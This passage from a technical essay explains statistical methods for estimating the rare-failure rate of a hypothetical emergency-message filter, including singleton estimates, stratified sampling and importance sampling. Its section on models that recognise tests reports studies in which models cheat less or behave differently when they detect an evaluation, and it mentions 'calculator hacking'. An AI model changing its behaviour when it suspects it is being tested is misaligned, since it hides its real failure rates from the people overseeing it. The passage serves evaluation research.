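The simplest coverage claim is that the developer has tested every category on a list. If the company's guidelines have 40 rules and the tests include messages for each one, coverage is 100 percent, even though the list may be incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and checks the replies. GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of failure, "calculator hacking", in which the model ran superficial searches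 as if the search tool were a calculator. A test of every category on an older list would have missed it. Williams and colleagues therefore check after each release whether the list left out an important kind of failure.

Another claim is that the classes nobody has seen have little total probability, which is called the missing mass. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, distinguishes the missing mass from the share of classes that testers have yet to find. The two can differ greatly. If testers know 7 of 1,000 failure classes, they have yet to find more than 99 percent of the classes, but the 7 they know might cause 90 percent of the misses.

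Statisticians use "coverage" differently. A method for calculating 95 percent confidence intervals has the right coverage if, over many repetitions of the test, 95 percent of the intervals contain the true failure rate. This needs no list of classes, because a random sample includes failures of every kind roughly in proportion to how often they happen. For the same reason, the interval doesn't show whether the known kinds of failure explain most of the rate. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one, guarantees that the set will contain the right answer with a stated frequency. As Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass*, that guarantee depends on calibration data that represent actual use.

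### Estimating the probability of unseen classes

The standard method for estimating the probability of classes that nobody has seen uses the classes that have appeared exactly once, known as singletons. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking Enigma codes.

Let $p_c$ be the probability that a random message belongs to class $c$. After $n$ independent messages, the class is still unseen with probability $(1-p_c)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

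$$E[M_n] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n.$$

Now suppose the sample had one more message. For class $c$ to appear exactly once among $n+1$ messages, it has to turn up in one of $n+1$ places and be absent from the other $n$. The probability of that is $(n+1)\,p_c(1-p_c)^n$. Adding this up over all classes gives the expected number of singletons, $E[S_{n+1}]$, and dividing by $n+1$ gives

$$\frac{E[S_{n+1}]}{n+1} = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n = E[M_n].$$

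*Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, states the identity in this form, which requires no knowledge of the number of classes or their probabilities. In practice, testers ignore the difference between $n$ and $n+1$ and estimate the missing mass as $s/n$, where $s$ is the number of singletons in the sample.

Informally, this works because a message is a singleton when its class doesn't appear in the rest of the sample. The share of singletons is therefore how often a randomly chosen message would have been new to someone who had already seen the others.

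Suppose nine of the 15 failures in the 300,000 random messages from the filter's log contain some version of "he won't wake up", and each of the other six is the only one of its kind. The messages that the filter handled correctly count as one large class. The chance that the next message shows a new kind of failure is then about 6/300,000, or 2 in 100,000, but if that message is a failure, the chance that it is of a new kind is about 6/15, or 40 percent.

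These two estimates agree. At 10 million messages a day, the first comes to about 200 misses from unseen classes, which is 40 percent of the 500 daily misses. A developer who reports "99.998 percent coverage" is right about messages, but the testers know the classes behind only about 60 percent of the filter's misses. An executive who hears the coverage figure will probably conclude that the testers know almost every way the filter fails.

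The per-message figure also improves when the filter gets more messages that nobody could misjudge. If the company started sending 90 million automated delivery notices a day through it, people would have to label about 3 million messages to find 15 failures. If six of those were again singletons, the estimated missing mass would fall to 2 in a million, but the filter would still miss 200 emergencies a day from unseen classes.

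Six is also a small count, so another sample from the same traffic could easily have contained three singletons or ten, which would have put the estimate at 100 or about 330 misses a day.

### Is the singleton share an upper bound?

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the singleton share, $s/n$, for judging when software is ready for release. They assume that every class seen at least twice is an ordinary class, and that every singleton comes from a reservoir of infinitely many classes, each too rare to appear twice. Under that model, $s/n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reservoir's probability. Some real singletons will be ordinary classes that happened to appear only once, so assigning them all to the reservoir overstates the unseen share. They conclude that the estimate tends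 to overstate users' risk, "never understating it".

That holds for the average over many samples, but it doesn't hold for each sample. Their own simulation has 20 equally likely bugs and gives these results:

| Encounters in the sample | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate reached the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2928 | 0.2766 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.0809 | 0.0765 | 57% |
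| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0059 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 100% |

With 25 encounters, the supposed upper bound was too low in 47 percent of the samples. With 100 encounters it held in 89 percent, but that is less reassuring than it looks. In about 89 percent of the 100-encounter samples, all 20 bugs had already appeared, so the true value was zero and any estimate would have reached it. In the rest, at least one bug was still unseen, so the true value was at least 0.05. The estimate could reach 0.05 only if five or more bugs had appeared exactly once, and the samples contained an average of 0.6 such bugs. The bound must therefore have failed in nearly every sample with a bug left to find.

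The emergency filter is a more extreme case. In 95 percent of 1,000-message tests, there are no failures and therefore no singletons, so the "upper bound" is zero, while the true missing mass is 5 in 100,000. Most of the other tests have one failure, which gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, 20 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but 95 of 100 developers would get a bound that is too low.

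The built-in caution is also very small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates a result that the expected singleton share exceeds the expected missing mass by at most $1/n$. For the sample of 300,000 messages, that is at most one singleton, while chance can easily change the number of singletons by two or three.

The denominator also leaves out users who have no trouble. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat each defect report as one draw from the user population, and in their simulation every draw is an encounter with a bug. The singleton share is then the chance that the next *report* describes a new defect, which corresponds to the filter's 6/15. To get the chance that the next user meets a new defect, the developer also has to count the users who met no defect. Taking 6/15 as the risk per message would overstate that risk by a factor of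 20,000.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against applying the method to public bug archives and instead recommend automatic crash data that record how many users each bug affects. In public archives, people tend to file a bug only once, however many users it affects, so nearly every bug looks like a singleton.

They also argue that the estimate accounts for defects hidden behind other defects, since nobody can reach the hidden one without getting past the visible one. This is true only until the visible defect is repaired. If a common crash stops 5 percent of users at the login screen, fixing it exposes all of those users to any defect behind it, and the singleton share never included that risk.

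### A bound that holds for a single sample

What a developer usually wants is a limit that is right with a stated probability for the one sample they have. Kalai and colleagues, who use missing mass to explain why language models invent facts, give such a limit from work by McAllester and Ortiz. If $N$ is the number of independent draws and $\gamma$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

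$$\left|M-\frac{s}{N}\right| \le \frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

With 10,000 messages and 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.051. The estimate could be off by 5 percentage points in either direction, which makes it useless for failures that happen once in 10,000 messages. With 300,000 messages, the margin is still 0.9 percentage points. For the filter, that margin would allow for more than 90,000 misses a day from unseen classes, compared with an estimate of 200. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 64 billion labelled messages, or more than 17 years of traffic.

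The margin is this wide because the formula has to work for every possible distribution, including those in which most messages belong to classes nobody has seen. A developer can get a much tighter upper limit on the rate of unseen failures by finding one for the overall failure rate, since unseen failures can't be more common than all failures together. But the overall limit doesn't show how much of the failure rate comes from unseen classes.

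A sharper formula would help only up to a point. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no method can reliably learn the missing mass without assumptions about the tail. The proof concerns relative error, so it doesn't contradict McAllester and Ortiz, whose margin of error is absolute. For rare failures, relative error is what matters. Mistaking a rate of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 100,000 is an error of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the filter would miss 1,000 emergencies a day instead of the expected 100.

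A single unknown kind of failure can cause trouble. If it occurs once in 300,000 messages, which is about 33 times a day, it has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the sample, and nothing else in the sample would indicate that it exists. Singletons are informative when there are many rare classes, because some of those classes will probably have shown up once. *STADS* hypothesizes that the rare classes already found contain almost all the information about the missing ones, and tests this on programs. Other methods rely on stronger assumptions, for example that the highest risk scores follow a straight line when plotted in a certain way.

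### How finely to draw the classes

The filter's 15 failures gave six singletons because the developer grouped them by probable cause. Other groupings are possible:

| Grouping | Classes | Singletons | Estimated chance that the next failure is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missed emergencies together | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| By probable cause | 7 | 6 | 40% |
| By exact wording | 15 | 15 | 100% |

None of these answers is wrong, because every new failure will be another missed emergency and will almost certainly have new wording. Grouping failures by probable cause is still the most useful, since a single repair may then remove a whole class.

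Pal and colleagues show the same effect with data from motion sensors. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in the data:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ in use and $N_n(x)$ is how often it appears among $n$ examples. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=1$, this is the missing mass. A higher $\tau$ also counts states that the data contain too few times to support a judgement about the model.

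One of their datasets has 1,533 five-second recordings of people walking, climbing stairs and so on. Defining states by activity alone gives 14 states. Dividing those by the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and dividing again by how vigorous the movement is gives 78. The estimated blind-spot mass goes up with each division, even though the recordings stay the same. Merging states can only raise the number of recordings in each state, so the estimate from a coarse grouping is a lower limit on the estimate from any finer division of it. The divisions have no natural stopping point, since with enough detail every recording is its own state.

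This makes the paper's main finding hard to interpret. With still finer states for a second set of sensor data, states with fewer than five examples held about 95 percent of the probability. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues chose how finely to divide both datasets, and a different choice would have given a different percentage, so the match is weak evidence for their claim that poor coverage is a general property of deployed systems. With only 275 admissions and so many diagnosis codes, most codes were unlikely to appear five times.

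Pal and colleagues introduce the singleton estimate, but they calculate their results using each state's observed frequency as its probability. This gives any state that never appeared a probability of zero, so the calculated missing mass is always zero.

Blind-spot mass measures kinds of input, not kinds of failure. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into a part from well-supported states and a part from the rest, and call the result a ceiling on accuracy. It would be a ceiling only if the model did badly on the rest. For example, even if the filter has never seen a message about a jellyfish sting, it may handle one correctly.

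One message can belong to several classes. A reader might tag a missed emergency as a joke, an overdose and a misspelling, and if all three tags are new, the message adds three singletons. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the 100th test run enters a long stretch of untested code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

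They solve this by counting the runs that contain at least one singleton, which in this example gives 3 out of 100. They took the method from Ma and Chao, who developed it for Chinese poetry, where characters also tend to occur together. In tests on eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. The developer of the filter can do the same by counting messages with a new tag instead of counting new tags.

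### Singletons from a generator

All of this assumes that the messages come from real traffic. The developer could instead calculate the singleton share for the 2,000 generated boundary inputs, which contain 100 failures in 12 classes. If four of those classes appear once, the chance that the next *generated* message shows a new kind of failure is about 4 in 2,000. The developer can use this estimate to decide whether to keep the generator running, but not to predict what users will send.

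If the generator never produces verse, the number of singletons will eventually drop to zero even though the inputs include no poems. A repetitive generator reaches zero sooner, so it appears to have better coverage. A generator with very varied output might keep producing singletons that no user would write. The developer can distort the figure further by removing paraphrases before counting, because this turns classes that appeared many times into singletons.

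Software testers face the same limit with fuzzers, programs that run other programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* states that its estimates hold only for the inputs a particular fuzzer can produce. If the fuzzer never produces a file above a certain size, the estimate excludes every bug that needs a larger one. Reweighting can correct for inputs that a generator produces too often or too rarely, but not for inputs it never produces.

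A search that learns from its results also violates an assumption of the singleton estimate, which requires each class's probability to stay constant throughout the test. A good search deliberately changes those probabilities. After the red team discovered that the filter misses emergencies written in verse, the team wrote more verse. Its 200 failures all belong to one class and include no singletons, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure is zero, even though the team had stopped looking for other kinds.

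*STADS* calls this adaptive bias and argues that it fades during a long test, because discoveries become less frequent and the probabilities change less. But a later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries. Each discovery makes related ones easier to reach, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time, but the counts still include all the inputs from when that chance was low. A tester who trusts the estimate may stop when actually reaching the target risk would take a test orders of magnitude longer.

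Estimators designed for this situation don't solve the problem yet. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on the same eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program and by about 2,600 on average. The other two were usually too high, by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Overestimating is safer, but an estimate that far off is little help in deciding when to stop.

When the generator is a language model, there is a simpler solution. The developer can use feedback for as long as it is productive, then freeze the model, prompts and seeds and draw a fresh batch. All the inputs in that batch come from the same distribution, so the singleton share is a fair estimate of how often the frozen generator would still produce something new.

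### When the sample doesn't match real use

Even a random sample from the log supports a claim about future users only under five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail for the filter |
|---|---|
| The messages are independent | One family describes the same emergency in three messages, so a class that should be a singleton appears three times |
| The test messages come from the operational distribution | The log leaves out users who have opted out of data sharing |
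| Usage is stable | A heatwave brings descriptions of heatstroke that nobody sent in spring |
| Users do not adapt | People come to trust the filter and stop spelling out that they need help |
| The filter behaves the same in tests and in use | A language model recognises a test and reads more carefully than usual |

Each of these failures can make the estimate too low, and the singleton count won't reveal it.

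Dependence between examples is easy to overlook. In Pal and colleagues' motion data, a new five-second recording starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring recordings share half their content. All 1,533 recordings come from two people. The number of independent examples must be far smaller than 1,533, and the data can't show how a third person walks. For the filter, sampling individual messages at random from a whole year is better than taking every message from one afternoon.

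Real logs also have gaps. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They had to leave out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and they say their results best represent the remaining traffic. If the emergency filter's log drops messages with photographs, the sample will contain no failures caused by a caption such as "is this normal??" under a picture of a swollen face.

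According to one argument, replaying real traffic largely reduces coverage to two problems, drawing enough conversations and having a method sensitive enough to spot the failures in them. Sample size limits which failures can show up. In a sample of 300,000 messages, a failure class needs to cause about 100 misses a day to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. Emergencies described in verse, which cause two misses a day, have a 6 percent chance. A larger sample won't help if its readers don't recognise the failure.

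Some kinds of use change faster than others. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the failure rates with those in the models' actual traffic. For ordinary chat, the old conversations predicted failure rates surprisingly well. Across all categories, 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and for three of the models the average error was roughly threefold. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. People hardly used chatbots that way when the conversations were collected.

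With recent logs, changes in usage seem to matter less than differences in the test environment. Williams and colleagues made their worst forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that respond differently. If the replay had matched the live system perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The filter's developer should therefore test through the live software, with the same instructions and settings, rather than through a copy set up for testing.

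There is less evidence about how users adapt. The replays keep the user's side of the conversation fixed and generate only the next reply, so they can't capture how people would have responded to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. People can also change their habits over months in ways that a simulated conversation won't show, and anyone trying to get past a filter will adapt much faster.

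### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A small classifier trained only to score messages is unlikely to do this, but a large language model used as the filter might.

Models have some of the information they would need to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. At the best layer, the classifier for every model scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are well short of perfect, and a difference in the activations doesn't mean that the model acts on it.

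Developers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Someone who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

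Some models now behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it). The result comes from a few days' work with one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

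Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, suggests something similar. In 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, a judge concluded from the model's internal states that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rate for this effect.

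*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting its success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

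This may explain part of the difference from Fable 5.2. The line that peralice added stated both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so other explanations are possible. In any case, a developer can't add a safety margin for test recognition without knowing which way recognition shifts the results.

If a model avoids some kind of failure whenever it detects a possible test, that kind of failure won't appear in testing, however many messages of the same sort are tried. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real use can help. In Williams and colleagues' replays, signs of test recognition were about as common as in live traffic, and far less common than in traditional tests.

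A model's suspicion that it is being tested is sometimes harmless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment. If a real user's message looks like a test question, the model will be just as suspicious in actual use, so the test still predicts its behaviour. If a cue exists only in the test environment, such as an unusual set of instructions, that inference no longer holds. Generated messages can contain such cues too. To check, the developer can mix generated and logged messages, send them all through the live software, and ask the model afterwards which ones it thinks came from a test.

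## Estimating the failure rate over real inputs

The simplest way to estimate the emergency filter's failure rate is to draw messages at random from its log, have people label them, and divide the number of failures by the number of messages drawn. This assumes that the log matches future traffic, the filter behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the people labeling make no mistakes.

### Random samples and the rule of three

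The 300,000 random messages contained 15 failures, a rate of 5 in 100,000. Clopper and Pearson's exact binomial interval, published in 1934, gives the range of true rates that fit such a count. At the lower end of the range, only 2.5 percent of samples would contain 15 or more failures, and at the upper end, only 2.5 percent would contain 15 or fewer. For the filter, this 95 percent interval runs from 2.8 to 8.2 in 100,000, or from about 280 to 825 misses a day.

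A sample without failures also gives an upper limit. If the true rate is $p$, all $n$ messages come through without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if the filter has no failures in a test of 1,000 messages, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. That would mean 30,000 misses a day, three times the number of emergencies it receives.

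Ruling out a failure rate above 5 in 100,000 takes 60,000 messages without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. The developer should plan to test more messages than that, because even a filter that fails once in 100,000 messages has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 60,000.

Measuring a rate precisely costs even more. The standard error of the estimated rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 queries. To measure that rate with a standard error of 1 in a million, a tester needs about

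$$n \approx \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

queries. That is a full day of the filter's traffic, and two readings of each message at WANLI's 12 cents would cost $2.4 million. For rare failures, the relative error depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains. A hundred failures give a standard error of 10 percent of the rate, while the filter's 15 give 26 percent.

### Dividing the traffic into strata

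The developer can find more failures with the same number of labels by labeling a larger share of the inputs where failures are common. Suppose a program sorts the whole log into three groups, or strata, and people label a random sample from each.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Messages labelled | Failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.9% | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
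| Borderline | 1% | 2,000 | 8 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Unusual format | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the traffic, and $k_h$ of its $m_h$ labelled messages are failures, the estimated rate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{m_h}.$$

For the filter, this gives $0.01 \times 0.004 + 0.001 \times 0.01$, or 5 in 100,000. The estimate is right on average however the program sorts the inputs, because the shares come from counting the whole log and each sample is random within its stratum. Poor sorting only makes the estimate less precise.

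The usual formula understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it treats a stratum with no observed failures as if its rate were known to be zero. It gives a standard error of 1.4 in 100,000, compared with 4.7 for a plain random sample of 23,000 messages. By the rule of three, the clear stratum could have a failure rate as high as 3 in 20,000. Since that stratum makes up 98.9 percent of the traffic, it alone could add about 15 in 100,000 to the overall rate, or nearly 1,500 misses a day.

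Adding the 5 in 100,000 from the other strata brings the upper limit to about 20 in 100,000. A plain random sample of 23,000 messages would probably have contained about one failure, which would have given an upper limit of 21 in 100,000. Stratifying greatly improved the best guess but barely lowered the upper limit.

This matters if the sorting program missorts a message. Suppose it puts "he won't wake up" in the clear stratum because the words are plain. The phrase accounts for perhaps 400 misses a day, but a sample of 20,000 clear messages would have a 45 percent chance of containing none of them. To lower the limit on the clear stratum's failure rate to 1 in 100,000, people would have to read almost 300,000 clear messages without finding a failure, about as many as they would need to read without strata.

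### What generated inputs can add

The filter failed on 100 of the 2,000 generated boundary inputs, or 5 percent, but on only 0.4 percent of the real borderline messages. A developer who multiplied the 5 percent by the borderline share of traffic would get 50 failures per 100,000 messages, ten times the estimate from real messages.

Generated inputs fail more often than real ones because the developer chose the seeds, prompted the generator for inputs near the policy line, and kept the results that looked hardest. No fixed factor corrects for this, because a new generator prompt could double the 5 percent failure rate without any change to the filter.

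The generated failures are still useful for deciding how to divide the real traffic. Once the developer learns from them that the filter misses overdoses mentioned in passing, he or she can search the log for messages that mention medicine without any words of alarm, make those messages a stratum, and label a random sample of 1,000. The rate then comes entirely from real messages. Emergencies in verse turn up about twice a day, so a year's log holds roughly 730, few enough for people to read them all if a program can find them.

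The developer has to choose the strata before labelling starts. Redrawing them afterwards around the failures in the sample can bias the estimate, so a developer who changes the strata needs to draw a new sample.

### Importance sampling

Strata make risky messages more common in the sample and then reduce their weight in the estimate. Importance sampling does the same for individual inputs. As before, $P(x)$ is the probability of message $x$ in operation and $p(x)$ is the probability that the filter fails on it. Let $Q$ be any other distribution of messages. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

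$$\sum_x P(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,p(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over messages drawn from $Q$. The developer can therefore draw $n$ messages from $Q$, which statisticians call the proposal distribution, and estimate the failure rate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the filter fails on message $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/Q$ is the message's weight. A failure that is 50 times as common in the sample as in operation counts for a fiftieth.

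The estimate is right on average only if $Q(x)$ is above zero for every user message $x$ that the filter might miss, a requirement called the support condition. If $Q$ never produces verse, the estimate leaves out every message in verse that the filter misses.

The estimate can still be unreliable if the proposal only narrowly meets the condition. Suppose the proposal for the filter is 40 percent clear messages, 50 percent borderline ones and 10 percent in unusual formats. The weights are then about 2.5, 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. A sample of 20,000 should contain about 40 borderline failures and 20 in unusual formats, which together give the correct estimate of 5 in 100,000. But a single failure on a clear message would add more than 12 in 100,000, more than tripling the estimate.

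Researchers see the same pattern when they reweight a model's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), where the proposal covered the failures worst, the estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear.

Defensive mixing limits the damage. The developer draws a fraction $\lambda$ of the messages from ordinary traffic and the rest from $Q$, so that the sampling distribution becomes

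$$\tilde Q(x) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(x) + \lambda\,P(x).$$

Since $\tilde Q(x)$ is at least $\lambda P(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, which is 10 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Mixing also satisfies the support condition, because every message that users send can now appear. But mixing can't make an unsuspected failure likely to appear. Of 20,000 messages, only 2,000 would come from ordinary traffic, and these would be no more likely to include an unknown failure than any other random sample of 2,000.

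If each message either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal draws only failing messages, each in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single draw would measure it. Building that proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, but a method that gets closer to it needs fewer labels.

### Why generated text is hard to reweight

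To treat the boundary generator as $Q$ and reweight its 100 failures, the developer needs two probabilities for every message, and both are hard to get.

$P(x)$ is the probability that a user sends exactly the message $x$. Most messages appear in the log once or never, so their counts give poor estimates of $P(x)$. The developer could train a language model on the log and use its probabilities instead, but small errors in the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) multiply over a message. If the model overstates the probability of each of 20 tokens by 10 percent, it overstates the probability of the message by a factor of 6.7.

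$Q(x)$ is the probability that the whole generation process produces the message. A language model's token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, give the probability of a text for only one prompt and one seed. Other prompts and seeds could produce the same text, so the developer would have to add up the probabilities for all of them, then account for paraphrase removal and any other filtering. Settings such as WANLI's top-p of 0.5 also give many texts a probability of exactly zero, which violates the support condition.

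Grouping the messages avoids these calculations. The developer could weight each generated overdose message by how common such messages are in the log. But this works only if the filter fails equally often on generated and real messages of the same kind. The failure rates of 5 percent and 0.4 percent for borderline messages show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### The five-nines study

The weights are easy to calculate when the inputs come from a template with known probabilities. Kim and colleagues used this approach to measure how often language models get simple arithmetic problems wrong. "Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

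The test problems came from nine templates, each made by taking a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and replacing its names and numbers with variables. In one, a person sees a fish of a certain length with several remoras attached, and the model has to calculate the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the fish's. Each template produced about 100,000 versions, all equally likely. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all small and now outdated. Each model answered a problem several times, and it failed if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

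The failures were highly concentrated on particular input values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. When asked for two-sevenths of 84 golf balls, the model multiplied wrongly and answered 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86 percent of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio included exactly one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. In a problem about areas of fruit, 81 percent of Gemini's failures involved the number 35.

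To exploit this concentration, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein introduced in 1999. It learns a proposal distribution in repeated rounds:

1. Start with every value of every variable equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. For each value, calculate its share of the failures, weighting each failure by $P/Q$ to undo the effect of the current proposal.
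4. Move the value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share, and draw the next batch.

After ten rounds, they mixed the proposal with the original distribution, using a $\lambda$ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling. Suppose the juggling problem had 20 possible fractions, so that 2/7 started with a probability of 5 percent. If 2/7 accounts for 82 percent of the failures, its probability should be about 55 percent after ten rounds and about 50 percent after mixing with $\lambda = 0.1$, so about half of the test problems would use it.

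The largest reduction was for Gemini on the fruit problem with votes among 16 answers, where importance sampling needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. With votes among 8 answers, the reduction for the same model and problem was only a factor of 2.75. Across the 17 combinations of model and template that had failures at the largest number of votes, the median reduction was a factor of about 4.6 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and for Gemini on one template there was no reduction.

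Even these figures are somewhat optimistic for a developer with a new model. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and reported the most efficient combinations, after checking that about 99 percent of their intervals contained the true rate. They could check this because they had stored enough answers to every problem to calculate the true rate. A developer with that much data wouldn't need importance sampling.

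The estimates separated models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On the fish problem, with votes among 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254 percent of the time, Gemini 0.0328 percent and Qwen 0.0614 percent. All three were more than 99.9 percent accurate, yet Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

These rates are still 25 to 61 times the five-nines level. When a model never failed on a template, Kim and colleagues could only give a binomial upper limit on its failure rate, which was 5.3 in a million at 99 percent confidence, based on a million draws. That limit is probably too low, because the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems and so weren't a million independent tests.

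They also left out combinations with too few failures for a reliable estimate. Rare failures are also a problem for the cross-entropy method, which can't improve its sampling until a batch contains a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even their largest batch of 100,000 problems has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The method also needs failures to be concentrated on a few values, which is less likely when a model answers only once and some of its errors are random.

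The biggest limitation for deployment is that real users' questions don't follow a uniform distribution over templates. If users never asked about sevenths, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem would fall by more than four-fifths. A developer can partly correct for this mismatch by taking the probability of each value from real logs. For the filter, a template might combine relatives, symptoms and medicines in the proportions found in the logs. The estimated failure rate would still apply only to messages that fit the template.

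### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a more general version of the problem, called low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property over a formally specified distribution of inputs, even when such outputs are too rare to appear in a random sample.

The researchers used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of Spanish tokens. The event they measured was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and picked 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate those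 probabilities with the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

One of the two approaches Wu and Hilton compared is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the target token. They used two importance sampling methods. The first adjusts the probability of each input token separately, based on how much that token raises the target's score. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time.

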